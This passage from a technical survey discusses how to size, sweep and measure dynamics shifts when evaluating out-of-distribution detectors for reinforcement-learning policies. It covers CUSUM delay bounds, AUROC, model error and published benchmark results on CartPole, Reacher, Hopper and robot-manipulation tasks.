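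A different approach is to draw many large changes at random and pool the results. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) studied policies trained with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They enlarged parts of four MuJoCo robots by random factors between 1.5 and 2.5. In Ant each leg got its own factor, while in Walker2D each leg grew as a whole. They also drew gravity from 0.5 to 4, friction from 0.1 to 50 and wind from 0 to 1. Each altered environment combined a random selection of these changes.

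Even the smallest change in body size is large, because a leg twice as big in every dimension has eight times the volume, and eight times the mass if its density stays the same. The gravity range is ambiguous. The paper gives it in metres per second squared, which would mean that gravity only gets weaker, but the main text describes both increases and decreases. That would make more sense if the numbers were multiples of normal gravity. Anyone who reuses the range should check the code.

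Random combinations make it hard to tune a detector to one particular fault. But a pooled score can't show which change was detected, and a drastic resizing can mask a failure to detect a change in friction. Bykovets and colleagues also removed the first ten states of each altered episode, because the new physics had little effect until the robot began to move. This gives cleaner examples of unfamiliar states but also removes the steps that an early warning depends on.

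The results from Bykovets and colleagues show why a detector's score is hard to interpret without the policy's return. In Walker2D, a detector based on the uncertainty of an ensemble's value estimates reached an AUROC of 0.97, but the ensemble policy earned a return of only 129 in the normal environment, compared with 2,959 for an ordinary policy. They attribute the high score to the policy's collapse, because its normal states hardly varied and almost anything else looked unusual. In Ant, the same kind of detector scored 0.17, which means its uncertainty was usually lower under the altered physics than under the normal physics.

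The favoured method, Masksembles, uses fixed, partly overlapping masks to make one network act as several. It scored between 0.76 and 0.88 on the four robots. Since 2022, benchmarks have moved towards separate scores for each type of change. Haider and colleagues' 2023 tests, for example, use five types, including scaled body mass and a constant force, each at a minor and a severe size.

### Starting from the loss of return

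A tester can first choose how much the shift should lower the return, then search for the parameter value that causes that drop. Nasvytis and colleagues set noise levels this way. They scaled the noise to the normal spread of each state variable, tried different strengths, and picked those that lowered the return by about 1%, 25% and 50%, which they called light, medium and strong.

Nasvytis and colleagues measured these percentages by training a new policy at each noise level until its return settled, then comparing it with a policy trained without noise. A 50% loss therefore means that the task became much harder even for a policy that had practiced with the noise. A frozen policy would probably lose more. The noise was also present from the start of every test episode. At the onset, each noise value began to depend on earlier ones, but the strength of the noise stayed the same. The 50%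 therefore describes the conditions throughout the run, and the loss caused by the change the detector had to find could be much smaller.

There may also be no shift size that produces the target loss in reward. Nasvytis and colleagues left Acrobot out of one set of tests because noise in its state tended to raise the reward. Physics shifts can also raise the reward, for instance when weaker gravity makes a landing easier.

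The method is easy to adapt to a frozen policy. The tester measures the average loss at a few parameter values, then narrows the interval around the target loss. The tester should search above and below the nominal value separately, because a 25% loss might require either 30% more mass or 60% less. The loss should also be measured only from the onset. In a 500-step CartPole run with the onset at step 200, losing half the total return means losing 250 of the remaining 300 points, which is close to immediate failure.

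Choosing each shift's size by how much it reduces the policy's return makes shifts in different parameters comparable. If a mass shift and a friction shift each reduce the return by 25% and a detector catches only the mass shift, the difference can't come from one shift being more harmful. But the calibration holds only for the policy used to measure the returns. In 2025, Aljaafari and colleagues reused the three noise levels and took their minor and severe physics shifts directly from Haider and colleagues. Reusing shift sizes keeps scores comparable between papers, but a tester with a new policy should measure the return again.

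### Severity scales

OOD-RL-Bench gives every fault a severity between 0 and 1, which makes it convenient to run many faults from one settings file, but the number has no common physical meaning. At a severity of 0.8, one fault makes the simulator's changes of state 2.2 times as large, another gives a sensor reading a 64% chance of dropping to zero, and a third delays readings by eight steps. Nothing suggests that these faults are equally harmful or equally easy to detect.

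Mittag and colleagues vary the severity for one combination, PEDM with scaled dynamics. Besides the AUROC, they report the share of clean steps the detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the altered ones. That share falls from 69.5% at a severity of 0.1 to 39.7% at 0.4 and 17.0% at 0.8. Even at the largest shift, the detector would therefore flag about one clean step in six. They don't report the return at each severity, so readers can't tell whether the shifts PEDM tends to miss are harmless.

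Labels such as "easy" and "hard" have a similar weakness, because they describe the change to the robot, while the resulting drop in score depends on the policy. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) borrows three such levels from Lyu and colleagues to compare ways of training policies from recorded data. An "easy" limit on joint movement lowered the score of one method, DROCO, by 19.3%, and lowered the scores of two others by more than half. An "easy" change in body shape lowered DROCO's score by 42.1% and the other two methods' scores by 62.4% and 78.9%.

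### Sweeping the magnitude

A tester can avoid most of these problems by trying many shift sizes and reporting all of them. This produces a graph for each parameter and policy, with the loss of return and the detector's score both plotted against shift size.

The values should lie on both sides of nominal and be closer together near it, for example at 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times nominal. The factor of 1 is the dummy switch, where the loss should be zero and the matched AUROC about 0.5. If the nominal value is zero, as for friction in CartPole, the axis has to show the parameter's value instead of a multiple of nominal. The sweep should extend until the policy clearly fails or the value stops making physical sense, and the tester should add points wherever either curve rises steeply.

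Every value should use the same seeds and onsets, so that differences along a curve come from the magnitude. If the loss has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across matched pairs, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 2 points. Running 100 shifted runs of 500 steps for each of eleven values takes 550,000 steps, less than three times the 210,000 that Mittag and colleagues used to train their LunarLander policy. All eleven values can share the same 100 clean runs, which add 50,000 steps.

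Results at a few shift sizes are not enough to predict how well a detector will do at others. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) tests 21 agents with three levels of actuator noise and two levels of external force, but only one change in gravity, so its gravity result can't show how detection varies with the size of the change. A larger disturbance doesn't always make detection easier. Aljaafari and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.70, 0.87 and 0.77 for light, medium and strong noise in Reacher's state. When Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro blurred the images in the video game Pong, their ensemble's average AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.834 as the blur increased, although it rose with increasing random noise.

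The sweep should cover several policies, preferably trained with different algorithms. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that changed dynamics harmed PPO more than any other type of shift tested, whereas deep Q-networks recovered from them almost completely. Those agents kept learning after the change, which a frozen policy can't do, but the finding still suggests that performance loss depends on the policy as well as the shift. The tester should also train each detector several times and plot the mean and spread of the results, not the best trial.

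### An illustrative sweep

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a one-legged robot hops forward with a frozen policy, and the tester changes the strength of its motors at the onset. A shift counts as harmful if it reduces the return after the onset by more than 10%. It counts as flagged if the detector raises an alarm in at least half of the shifted runs, with the threshold set so that it raises an alarm in 1% of clean runs.

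| Motor strength (× nominal) | Return lost | Runs with an alarm | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 62% | 97% | Harmful and flagged |
| 0.80 | 38% | 71% | Harmful and flagged |
| 0.90 | 17% | 18% | Harmful and unseen |
| 0.95 | 3% | 5% | Harmless and unseen |
| 1.00 | 0% | 1% | Nominal |
| 1.05 | 0% | 4% | Harmless and unseen |
| 1.10 | 1% | 16% | Harmless and unseen |
| 1.20 | 2% | 68% | Harmless but flagged |
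| 1.30 | 4% | 95% | Harmless but flagged |
| 1.50 | 35% | 100% | Harmful and flagged |

The detector responds about equally to stronger and weaker motors, because both make the next state differ from the prediction. Weaker motors affect the policy more, because they sometimes can't produce enough force to recover from a stumble, whereas the policy corrects for the extra force of slightly stronger motors at the next step.

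Linear interpolation between the tested points puts the harmful but undetected region between about 0.84 and 0.93 times normal motor strength. The tester should run more values there, since the robot would need an alarm and usually wouldn't get one. A more sensitive detector or a policy that tolerates weaker motors would narrow the region. If the policy lost less than 10% of its return at every strength down to 0.8, the region would disappear with no change to the detector.

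In the harmless but flagged region, at 1.20 and 1.30, the detector correctly detects that the physics has changed, but stopping the robot would do more harm than letting it continue. The alarm is an error if it triggers an emergency stop, but useful if it only adds a note to a maintenance log.

Any single row would be misleading about this detector. A tester who tried only 0.70 would report an alarm in 97% of runs, while one who tried only 0.90 would report an alarm in 18%. The cut-offs of 10% and one half are also choices, so the tester should publish the two curves and let readers apply their own cut-offs.

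### Why one magnitude can favour one detector

Detectors improve at different rates as the shift grows. Squaring the residuals makes a detector much more sensitive to large shifts than to small ones. Suppose its model's average squared error is 4 units without a shift, and a 10% shift adds 1 unit. The average score rises from 4 to 5, which normal variation can easily hide. If the residual caused by the shift grows in proportion to its size, a 40% shift adds 16 units and raises the average score to 20.

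A detector that looks for patterns over a window of steps can detect a shift too small to show in any single step. It may lose this advantage when the shift is large, because the episode may end soon after the window fills with steps from the changed physics. In Nasvytis and colleagues' CartPole tests, DEXTER, which uses such a window, did better than PEDM on minor changes in body mass but worse on severe ones.

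How the shift size is chosen can affect which detector performs best. Keeping only shifts that make the policy fail tends to help detectors that react to unfamiliar states or large residuals, while keeping only mild shifts tends to help detectors that accumulate evidence. If two detectors' curves cross, the useful result is the shift size at which they cross and how much return the policy loses there.

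## Measuring how detectable a shift is

A shift is easy to detect when it changes the next state by more than the detector's usual errors. The size of that change relative to those errors limits how early any detector can raise a reliable alarm. A tester who knows this limit can tell whether a detector failed to catch a shift in time because it is weak or because no detector could have done so.

### Signal against noise

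Suppose a detector predicts the pole's angular velocity in CartPole, and under nominal physics its residuals follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 radians per second. When the pole leans by 0.05 radians, the earlier gravity shift from 9.8 to 11 moves the mean by 0.0019 radians per second, and a 10% stronger push moves it by 0.029. A few residuals are enough to detect the stronger push. The gravity shift moves the mean by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a single residual provides almost no evidence of it.

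The Kullback-Leibler divergence expresses this comparison as a number. If $p_0$ is the distribution of the next state $s'$ under the nominal physics and $p_1$ is its distribution under the new physics, given the same current state and action, the divergence is

$$D = \int p_1(s')\,\log\frac{p_1(s')}{p_0(s')}\,ds'$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely a particular next state is under the new physics than under the old. The integral averages this over the next states that occur under the new physics. Subtracting the same prediction from every next state doesn't change the result, so residuals give the same divergence.

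If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their centres differ by $\delta$, the integral reduces to

$$D = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This gives a divergence of 0.0186 for the gravity shift and 4.3 for the stronger push. A typical step after the gravity shift raises the odds in favour of the new physics by about 2%, while a typical step after the push shift multiplies them by about 70. Doubling a shift quadruples its divergence, and doubling the noise divides the divergence by four. If the detector also monitors the cart's velocity and the noise in the two variables is independent, the divergences for the two variables add.

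The Gaussian formula covers only a change in the average. Nasvytis and colleagues tested a change in which random noise starts to depend on its own previous values, as the vibration of a loose joint might. On a signal consisting only of such noise, PEDM scored an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, while DEXTER, which examines ten steps at a time, scored 0.89. A calculation that treats every step separately can miss evidence in their order.

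### The shortest possible delay

CUSUM adds up weak evidence over time. Aljaafari and colleagues trace the rule to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio with each new observation until it crosses one of two boundaries. The most efficient form of CUSUM adds $\log(p_1/p_0)$ at each step instead of the anomaly score used by the detectors described earlier. Before the onset, this logarithm is negative on average, so the sum stays near zero. After the onset, the sum climbs by an average of $D$ per step.

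If the tester wants an average of at least $\gamma$ steps between false alarms, a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is high enough. The sum then reaches the threshold after about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log\gamma}{D}$$

steps. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no detector with the same false alarm rate can have a shorter worst-case average delay. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that this form of CUSUM is the best possible at any false alarm rate, by the same measure of delay.

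Suppose the tester accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, or one in every 20 full-length CartPole episodes. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. The formula gives about 495 steps for the gravity shift, which is nearly a full episode, and about 2 steps for the stronger push.

The figure of 495 is too pessimistic, though. When each step adds so little evidence, the sum moves slowly, and a threshold of $\log\gamma$ produces far fewer false alarms than the tester allows. The tester can therefore lower the threshold. A standard approximation treats the sum as a continuous random walk and gives

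$$\gamma = \frac{e^{b}-b-1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{e^{-b}+b-1}{D}$$

where $b$ is roughly the threshold. Solving the left-hand equation for the gravity shift gives $b = 5.26$, and the delay is then about 230 steps. If gravity changes at step 200 of a 500-step episode, even this ideal detector would often raise its alarm only in the last hundred steps.

The table applies both formulas to the 10% shifts from the earlier comparison, using the pole's angular velocity alone.

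| Parameter raised by 10% | Divergence per step | Delay, simple formula | Delay, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push force | 4.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cart mass | 3.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half-length of pole | 3.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gravity | 0.012 | 740 | 310 |
| Pole mass | 0.0034 | 2,700 | 790 |

Delays of two or three steps are only rough, because both formulas ignore how far the sum overshoots the threshold on its last step.

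When gravity shifts to 11, reducing false alarms from one per 10,000 steps to one per 100,000 lengthens the detection delay only from about 230 steps to about 350. Noise has a larger effect, and halving its standard deviation to 0.005 shortens the delay to about 75 steps. A tester who wants earlier alarms will therefore usually gain more from a better model than from a looser threshold.

Accumulating residuals over many steps also matters most for small shifts. A detector that judges each residual separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 4,700 steps on average to flag the gravity shift, but about 5 to flag the stronger push.

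### What the calculation assumes

The ideal detector is designed with advance knowledge of which parameter will change and by how much. A real detector takes longer because it has to estimate the size and direction of the change from the data or try many possibilities at once.

The calculation also holds the pole at a constant lean of 0.05 radians, but a good policy keeps it closer to upright. At a lean of 0.01 radians, the gravity effect is a fifth as large and the corrected delay rises to about 2,000 steps. At 12 degrees, where the episode is about to end, the delay would be about 22 steps. The average divergence therefore depends on the states the policy visits as well as on the shift.

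The direction of the effect also depends on the state. Stronger gravity pushes the pole further left when it leans left and further right when it leans right, so the two effects cancel if a detector averages the residuals. The ideal detector avoids this by comparing each residual with the effect expected in that state.

Finally, the noise has to be independent from step to step, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a simulator.

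### From noise to AUROC

The same ratio of shift to noise also determines AUROC. If the detector's score is the residual itself, with its sign, and the shift always pushes in the same direction, the AUROC per step is

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the score is the squared residual, the AUROC falls to $A^2 + (1-A)^2$. The table shows both, with the corrected delay for one false alarm per 10,000 steps.

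| Shift as a multiple of the noise | AUROC, signed residual | AUROC, squared residual | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 605 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 217 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2 |

A shift with a per-step AUROC of only 0.64 can be detectable within 50 steps if the detector combines evidence across steps well. A tester who rejects a detector for its low per-step AUROC may therefore be rejecting a usable one.

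The column for squared residuals shows the effect of PEDM's squaring, which discards the direction of each residual. For a small shift, most of the evidence is in the direction. Keeping only the squared residuals would raise the best possible delay for detecting the gravity shift from about 230 to about 2,900 steps, or nearly six full episodes. For a shift three times the size of the noise, squaring has almost no effect on the delay.

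A detector for small shifts should therefore look for residuals that are consistently biased in one direction. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) describes a detector that models the training environment's transition function and captures the bias in the model's behaviour when the dynamics change subtly. The paper reports a low false positive rate, but only from preliminary tests in CARLA, a driving simulator.

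### Model error as the noise floor

Most simulators add no noise. Gymnasium's CartPole randomizes the starting state, but the equations determine every step after that exactly. With a perfect model, the nominal residual would always be zero, and any shift that alters the motion would be detectable on the first step it affects. The gravity shift changes the angular velocity by more than 60,000 times the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers Gymnasium uses to report it.

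Chobanov notes that earlier research on detecting changed dynamics concentrated on noise-free, deterministic environments, and Haider and colleagues explicitly restrict their 2024 study to deterministic ones. In such an environment, a shift that seems undetectable is usually hidden by the detector's own model error. A low AUROC then reflects the model at least as much as the shift, and a larger network or more clean data may raise the score without any change to the physics.

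Model error also differs from random noise because it repeats. A network makes the same error every time it sees the same state and action, so a pole that stays near one angle for 100 steps produces nearly the same error 100 times, and averaging doesn't remove it. If that error is 0.002 radians per second, it is as large as the effect of the gravity shift, and CUSUM will accumulate it as if gravity had changed. The tester then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which delays the detection of real shifts.

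The error can also vary with the phase of the task, as the null runs in OOD-RL-Bench suggested. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended that benchmark to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten trained policies per environment. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a shift in clean runs.

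Their own detector handles the noise floor in three steps. It first estimates the covariance of the model's residuals on clean runs, so that an error in a variable the model predicts well counts for more than the same error in one it predicts badly. It then corrects the score at each time step by subtracting the average clean score for that step and dividing by the spread of the clean scores. Finally, it averages the last 20 corrected scores. At a severity of 0.6, averaging over 20 steps rather than using one added 0.040 to the AUROC, and the time-step correction added 0.009.

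These gains are modest. If the noise were independent and the bias in the residuals constant, averaging 20 signed residuals would raise the AUROC for the CartPole gravity shift from 0.55 to 0.73. Mittag and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which discards the sign, and part of the model error repeats from step to step. Most of the faults they tested were also already easy to detect, which left less room for improvement.

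A tester who wants a noise floor that doesn't depend on the network can add noise to the simulator. Where the noise enters makes a difference:

- Random forces on the body change the motion itself. Their effects build up over time, so a longer prediction helps about as much as averaging the same number of one-step residuals.
- Sensor noise changes only the readings. A one-step residual compares two noisy readings, so noise of 0.01 in each produces residual noise of about 0.014, and the divergence halves. But a prediction ten steps ahead still compares two readings, while the effect of the gravity shift on the velocity has grown roughly tenfold, to about 0.019. Longer predictions therefore help much more.

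Chobanov's detector detects changed dynamics in noisy and non-deterministic versions of simple tasks, so noise does not rule out detection. The tester should still report the type and size of the noise, because an AUROC from a noisy simulator isn't comparable with one from a clean simulator.

### Estimating detectability before the test

A tester can estimate the divergence of a shift without running any shifted episodes. The tester takes a few thousand states and actions from clean runs, copies each state into a nominal and a shifted simulator, and advances both by one step. The difference between the two next states is $\delta$. The spread of the detector's residuals on separate clean runs gives the noise. With several state variables, the formula becomes

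$$D = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean residuals. Averaging this over the sampled states gives a divergence for the shift, and the corrected formula turns it into a delay.

The estimate is only a guide, because a shifted run will drift into other states and model error isn't independent noise. It is most useful when compared with the detector's actual delay. If the estimate is 10 steps and the detector takes 150, either the detector isn't using all the available evidence or its errors are correlated from step to step. If the estimate is 2,000 steps and episodes last 500, a missed shift is little evidence of a poor detector. Plotting the divergence at each state also shows which states provide the evidence, which may be only those during landings.

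### Results for minor and severe shifts

Published scores show how the size of a shift affects detector performance. Nasvytis and colleagues tested both PEDM and DEXTER on the minor and severe CartPole and Reacher scenarios that Haider and colleagues used in 2023. One scenario multiplies the body's mass, and another multiplies the policy's commands, which imitates a stronger or weaker motor. The table gives the delays for each detector combined with CUSUM. A missed shift counts as about 200 steps, the length of an episode.

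| Task and shift | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER AUROC | PEDM delay | DEXTER delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, minor mass | 0.60 | 0.75 | 151 | 46 |
| CartPole, severe mass | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3 | 51 |
| CartPole, minor motor | 0.59 | 0.76 | 153 | 45 |
| CartPole, severe motor | 0.94 | 0.64 | 2 | 50 |
| Reacher, minor mass | 0.64 | 0.71 | 199 | 54 |
| Reacher, severe mass | 0.56 | 0.73 | 201 | 52 |
| Reacher, minor motor | 0.62 | 0.73 | 200 | 54 |
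| Reacher, severe motor | 0.95 | 0.69 | 197 | 53 |

In CartPole, PEDM behaves as the theory predicts for a detector that squares its residuals. It barely detects the minor mass shift but flags the severe one almost immediately. The average delay of 151 steps for the minor shift probably includes many complete misses. If every alarm had come after 3 steps, as with the severe shift, about three quarters of the minor shifts would have had to go undetected to produce that average.

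The ten scenarios also include noise or a constant offset in the commands and a constant external force. DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM in nine of the ten minor versions, while PEDM had the higher AUROC in nine of the ten severe ones. In nine of the ten scenarios, DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe version than for the minor one, which Nasvytis and colleagues attribute to the window of steps DEXTER needs.

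The exception is the severe mass shift in Reacher, on which PEDM scored 0.56, lower than on the minor shift. The way the arm is modeled may explain this. In Gymnasium's version of Reacher, each joint has a fixed extra inertia hundreds of times larger than that of the arm itself, so doubling the mass of the links would change their acceleration by only about 0.1%. If the benchmark's arm has a similar setting, the "severe" shift hardly changes the motion, and the low score does not indicate a weakness in the detector. The one-step comparison above would show whether this is the case.

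On Reacher's severe motor shift, PEDM ranked the steps almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95) but took an average of 197 steps to raise an alarm. For a severe constant force, its AUROC was 0.98 and its average delay was 201 steps. The threshold may be the cause. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but CUSUM adds up their sizes, so a few clean episodes with very large errors can raise the threshold too high for the sum to reach. With fewer than 100 clean episodes for calibration and a 1% target, the single worst episode in effect sets the threshold.

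The way Nasvytis and colleagues report AUROC could also contribute. They print the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, because an unusually low score can also indicate an anomaly. If a detector's scores fall after the shift and its true AUROC is 0.18, they therefore report 0.82. Their CUSUM rule reacts only to high scores, so it would never fire in that case. PEDM's result for a minor command offset in CartPole, an AUROC of 0.82 with a delay of 200 steps, fits this pattern. A tester should report the original AUROC, even when it is below 0.5.

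The labels "minor" and "severe" are also hard to interpret. Nasvytis and colleagues don't state the multiplication factors, and Aljaafari and colleagues, who reuse the same levels, refer readers to the 2023 paper for them. Without the factors, the results show that PEDM performs better on larger CartPole mass shifts, but not how much extra mass the improvement requires. Anyone who reuses the scenarios should take the factors from the original benchmark and report them with the scores.

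### DEEDEE's two statistics

DEEDEE, from Aljaafari and colleagues, tests how little information a detector needs. For each state variable it takes the last ten readings and computes their average. It also computes how close the latest reading is to the nine before it:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and the other nine, and the tester chooses $s$ and $\sigma$. An isolation forest for each variable then scores the two numbers. On 45 episodes of the arm task Pusher, training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

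DEEDEE's advantage on physics shifts is mainly speed. Across the minor and severe versions of five scenarios in Pusher and Reacher, it scored higher than DEXTER in only three of 20 comparisons and tied in five. For body mass shifts, DEEDEE scored 0.85 (minor) and 0.83 (severe) in Pusher, and 0.72 on both versions in Reacher.

In seven of the ten pairs, DEEDEE's AUROC is identical to two decimal places for minor and severe shifts. This is suspicious, because a detector that responds to the shift should usually respond differently to a larger one. A score that merely changes over the course of an episode would produce this pattern, because the benchmark compares steps before and after the onset in the same run. For example, an arm that has reached its target gives different average readings from one still moving toward it, whatever its mass. A comparison with matched clean runs would show how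 much of the 0.72 is due to the shift.

Testing each statistic alone strengthens this suspicion. For mass shifts in Reacher, the average scored 0.68 and the closeness measure scored 0.51, so nearly all the apparent detection came from where the arm was rather than from how its readings changed within the window.

One comparison in the paper also seems to contain a copying error. Aljaafari and colleagues give DEXTER's scores for Reacher's mass shifts as 0.85 and 0.88, but Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The higher pair is identical to DEXTER's scores for mass shifts in Pusher, while the other eight DEXTER scores for Reacher match the earlier paper. With the original scores, DEEDEE and DEXTER are about equal on Reacher's mass shifts.

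### What a detection guarantee covers

None of these scores comes with a guarantee about the next shift. Prashant and colleagues try to provide one in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, which compress the next state and then reconstruct it using the current state as a guide. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar transition.

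Prashant and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new score among scores from known data. The tester collects reconstruction errors in the training environment, sorts them in ascending order, and picks a tolerance $\delta$ (unrelated to the shift in the formulas above). The threshold is the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list, and the detector raises an alarm when the errors of all five networks exceed it. They state that this guarantees a true positive rate of $1-\delta$, meaning that the detector flags at least that share of anomalous transitions.

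The calibration data can't support that guarantee on their own, because they contain no shifted transitions. With $\delta = 0.05$, 95% of the clean errors lie above the threshold. The detector would flag 95% of shifted transitions only if it used a single network and the shift didn't make the errors smaller. A change in friction while a robot is in mid-air leaves the errors the same, so the detector can't distinguish it from normal operation.

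Requiring all five networks to agree weakens the guarantee further. Each network's error has about a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, so the chance that all five errors exceed it could be as low as 75%. The same bound applies to clean transitions, so the detector would flag at least three quarters of normal steps. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high true positive rate brings a high false positive rate. They use several networks to reduce false positives and leave further improvement to future work.

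Conformal prediction is better suited to limiting false alarms. If the tester sets the threshold above 95% of the clean errors, the error on a new clean transition has about a 5% chance of exceeding it, provided the transition resembles the calibration data. This limit applies per step rather than per episode, and it does not guarantee how many shifts the detector will catch or how soon.

The detector's AUROC doesn't depend on the guarantee. In each environment, Prashant and colleagues ran 1,000 clean episodes, 500 episodes with random parameter values, and 500 with randomly disturbed actions. The table shows the results for the parameter changes.

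| Environment | Five autoencoders | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.581 |
| Ant | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.512 |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.579 |
| CartPole | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.633 |

The new detector clearly outperformed PEDM in LunarLander and CartPole and was about equal to it in the other two environments. In CartPole, the uncertainty-based DropConnect detector scored slightly higher than the new detector, at 0.750.

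These scores are low for such large changes. CartPole's gravity ranged from 0.1 to 50 and its cart mass from a tenth to ten times nominal. However, the scores pool all parameters and shift sizes, and some shifts affect a single step much more than others. Making the cart ten times heavier has a large effect, while changing the pole's mass, which ranged from 0.01 to 1, has little effect near its nominal value. The pooled AUROC doesn't show whether the detector missed small shifts, shifts in the pole's mass, or some shifts of every kind. Separate scores for each parameter and shift size would show which it missed.

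## Measuring the harm a shift does

A tester can estimate how detectable a shift is from single steps, but the harm it does appears only after the policy has acted under the new physics for a while. The size of the shift does not reliably predict that harm. Danesh and Fern's gravity changes of at most about 7% reduce their Ant policy's return by about 40%, whereas one of the policies described below handles objects four times heavier than normal almost as well as before.

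### One shift, several policies

Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on robust training, in which researchers test several policies in the same altered environments. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained policies against an adversary, a second network that pushes on the robot and earns reward when the policy does badly. In Hopper, the best policy trained this way earned a return of 3,590 under normal physics, close to the best ordinary policy's 3,614. Pinto and colleagues then changed the torso's mass and the friction at test time. The ordinary policies' returns fell significantly when friction differed from training, while those of the adversarially trained policies held up better. The paper omits Swimmer, a three-link robot that moves through a viscous fluid, from these tests because mass and friction hardly affected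 its policy.

That paper shows the sweeps only as curves, but a later one, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), gives numbers. Its tests multiplied the friction of some parts of Hopper and its floor by 1.3 and the rest by 0.7. In one combination, an ordinary PPO policy scored 410, a policy trained against one adversary scored 1,170, and a policy trained against three scored 2,210. In another, the same kinds of policy scored 560, 490 and 610, so the advantage of adversarial training almost vanished.

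The foot's friction probably explains the difference. In the standard Hopper model, the foot's friction coefficient is 2.0 and the floor's is 1.0. Because the larger value applies, the foot sets the contact friction in all eight combinations, so they amount to about two tests, one with lower foot friction and one with higher. The policy trained against three adversaries earned at least 2,080 in each of four combinations that lowered the foot's friction, and about 600 in two that raised it. The last two combinations fit this pattern only if someone swapped their labels, which seems likely because the results table lists them in reverse order.

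In Ant, Vinitsky and colleagues gave three body parts a friction factor of 0.9 and the others 0.1. The ordinary policy earned 590 or 5,240 depending on which three parts had the higher friction, so reporting only "friction between 0.1 and 0.9" omits a detail that can greatly change the measured harm.

The two studies disagree about whether one adversary is enough. Vinitsky and colleagues measured an average return in Hopper of 1,094 with one adversary and 1,182 with none, across a grid of masses and frictions. They suspect that the earlier method worked because its designers chose by hand where the adversary could push. Training on randomly varied mass and friction wasn't reliable either. It raised the average in Hopper to 2,662 but lowered it in HalfCheetah from 5,659 to 3,864, even though training and testing used the same ranges. The tables don't include returns under normal physics, so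 some of the low scores may reflect weak policies rather than harmful shifts.

In recent sweeps, the harm from a shift also depends on the policy. *PiHand* (2026) compares three policies that control simulated hands to move objects along a set path. One builds on movements learned from recordings of hands and objects together, another builds on movements learned from recordings of hands alone, and the third learns joint commands from scratch. The table gives their success rates.

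| Object mass (× nominal) | Hand-and-object movements | Hand movements only | Joint commands from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.7% |
| 1 | 72.4% | 62.8% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 20.6% | 27.6% |

With the friction halved, each policy lost only 5% to 8% of its success rate. A tester who changed only the friction would have concluded that the three policies were about equally robust. Each policy was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap at four times the mass is large.

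The harm a shift does can also depend on how a trained network is used. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) repeated the torso-mass and friction sweeps in Hopper with and without planning at run time. Before each action, the planner simulates the next few steps with a learned model and assumes each step turns out somewhat worse than predicted. With the planner, the return fell less under the changed physics, without further training. A tester should therefore treat any such planner as part of the frozen policy.

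### Tasks and combinations

The harm a shift does depends as much on the task as on the policy. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the objects in a set of robot-arm tasks 100 times heavier without changing how they looked. One policy's success rate fell from 98.8% to 58.0%. Averaged over five policies, the success rate was 49.2% on tasks that involve lifting an object into a basket and 24.4% on tasks with many stages, while on two other groups of tasks the policies still succeeded in most episodes.

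*RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varied 13 attributes at once for a two-armed robot, including mass, friction and joint damping. The success rates of five policies fell from 77–93% to 32–44%. The policy that was worst at moving a can to a pot (2% success, against 50% for the best policy) was the best at emptying a bin (65%). Before each test, the researchers checked that a planning program could still complete the task, so impossible tasks don't explain the losses. The 13 attributes also include the camera's position and the table's height, so not all of the loss is due to physics.

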